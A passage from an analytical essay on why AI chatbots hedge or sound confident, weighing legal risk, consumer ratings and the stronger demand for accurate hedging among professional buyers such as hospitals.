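The case is a warning to any business that lets a chatbot speak for it, but it isn't clearly a reason to make chatbots hedge. The airline knew its own refund policy, so the obvious fix was to make the chatbot state it correctly. It is also much easier to show that a wrong answer about a refund cost someone money than that a wrong answer about a drug made someone ill.

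Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies to mislead customers about their products, so a company that advertised an unreliable chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice could get into legal trouble. The easiest response would be to tone down the advertising or add a general disclaimer, but neither tells users which answers to check. If legal worries were the main influence on how models answer, "I am not a doctor" should have been one of the last phrases they dropped. The phrase has nearly disappeared, which suggests that companies either weren't very worried or thought warnings elsewhere, such as in their terms of use, were enough.

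### Consumer chatbots and professional tools

The commercial pressure against hedging is probably strongest in consumer chatbots. Lay users react to tone immediately, often never discover mistakes, and can easily switch to another chatbot. A company whose chatbot hedged more than its rivals' would get lower ratings straight away, while much of the benefit would go to users who never knew they had avoided a mistake.

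A hospital buying an AI tool for its pharmacists, by contrast, can test the tool on questions with known answers and count the errors before signing a contract. It may have to pay for mistakes, and its staff can check a doubtful answer and recognize a good one, so hedges that flag answers that are actually wrong save it time and money. A second pharmacist or an audit will also find many of the errors, which puts the hospital closer to the top row of the earlier table, where hedging is easily worthwhile.

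This comparison rests on reasoning about incentives, not on data about what hospitals buy. A confident demonstration may impress some professional buyers as easily as it impresses anyone else, especially if the managers who choose the tool don't use it themselves. The survey of what people want from chatbots covered consumers, and the experiments on advisers mostly asked members of the public about sports.

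Demand from professionals could still help lay users if companies sell both groups the same underlying model. Once a developer has trained a model to hedge accurately for hospitals, using that ability in a consumer chatbot should cost little extra. But a business that buys the model to serve its own customers may not want it to hedge. A pharmacy worried about lawsuits might keep the hedges, while a shop selling supplements might tell the chatbot to sound sure.
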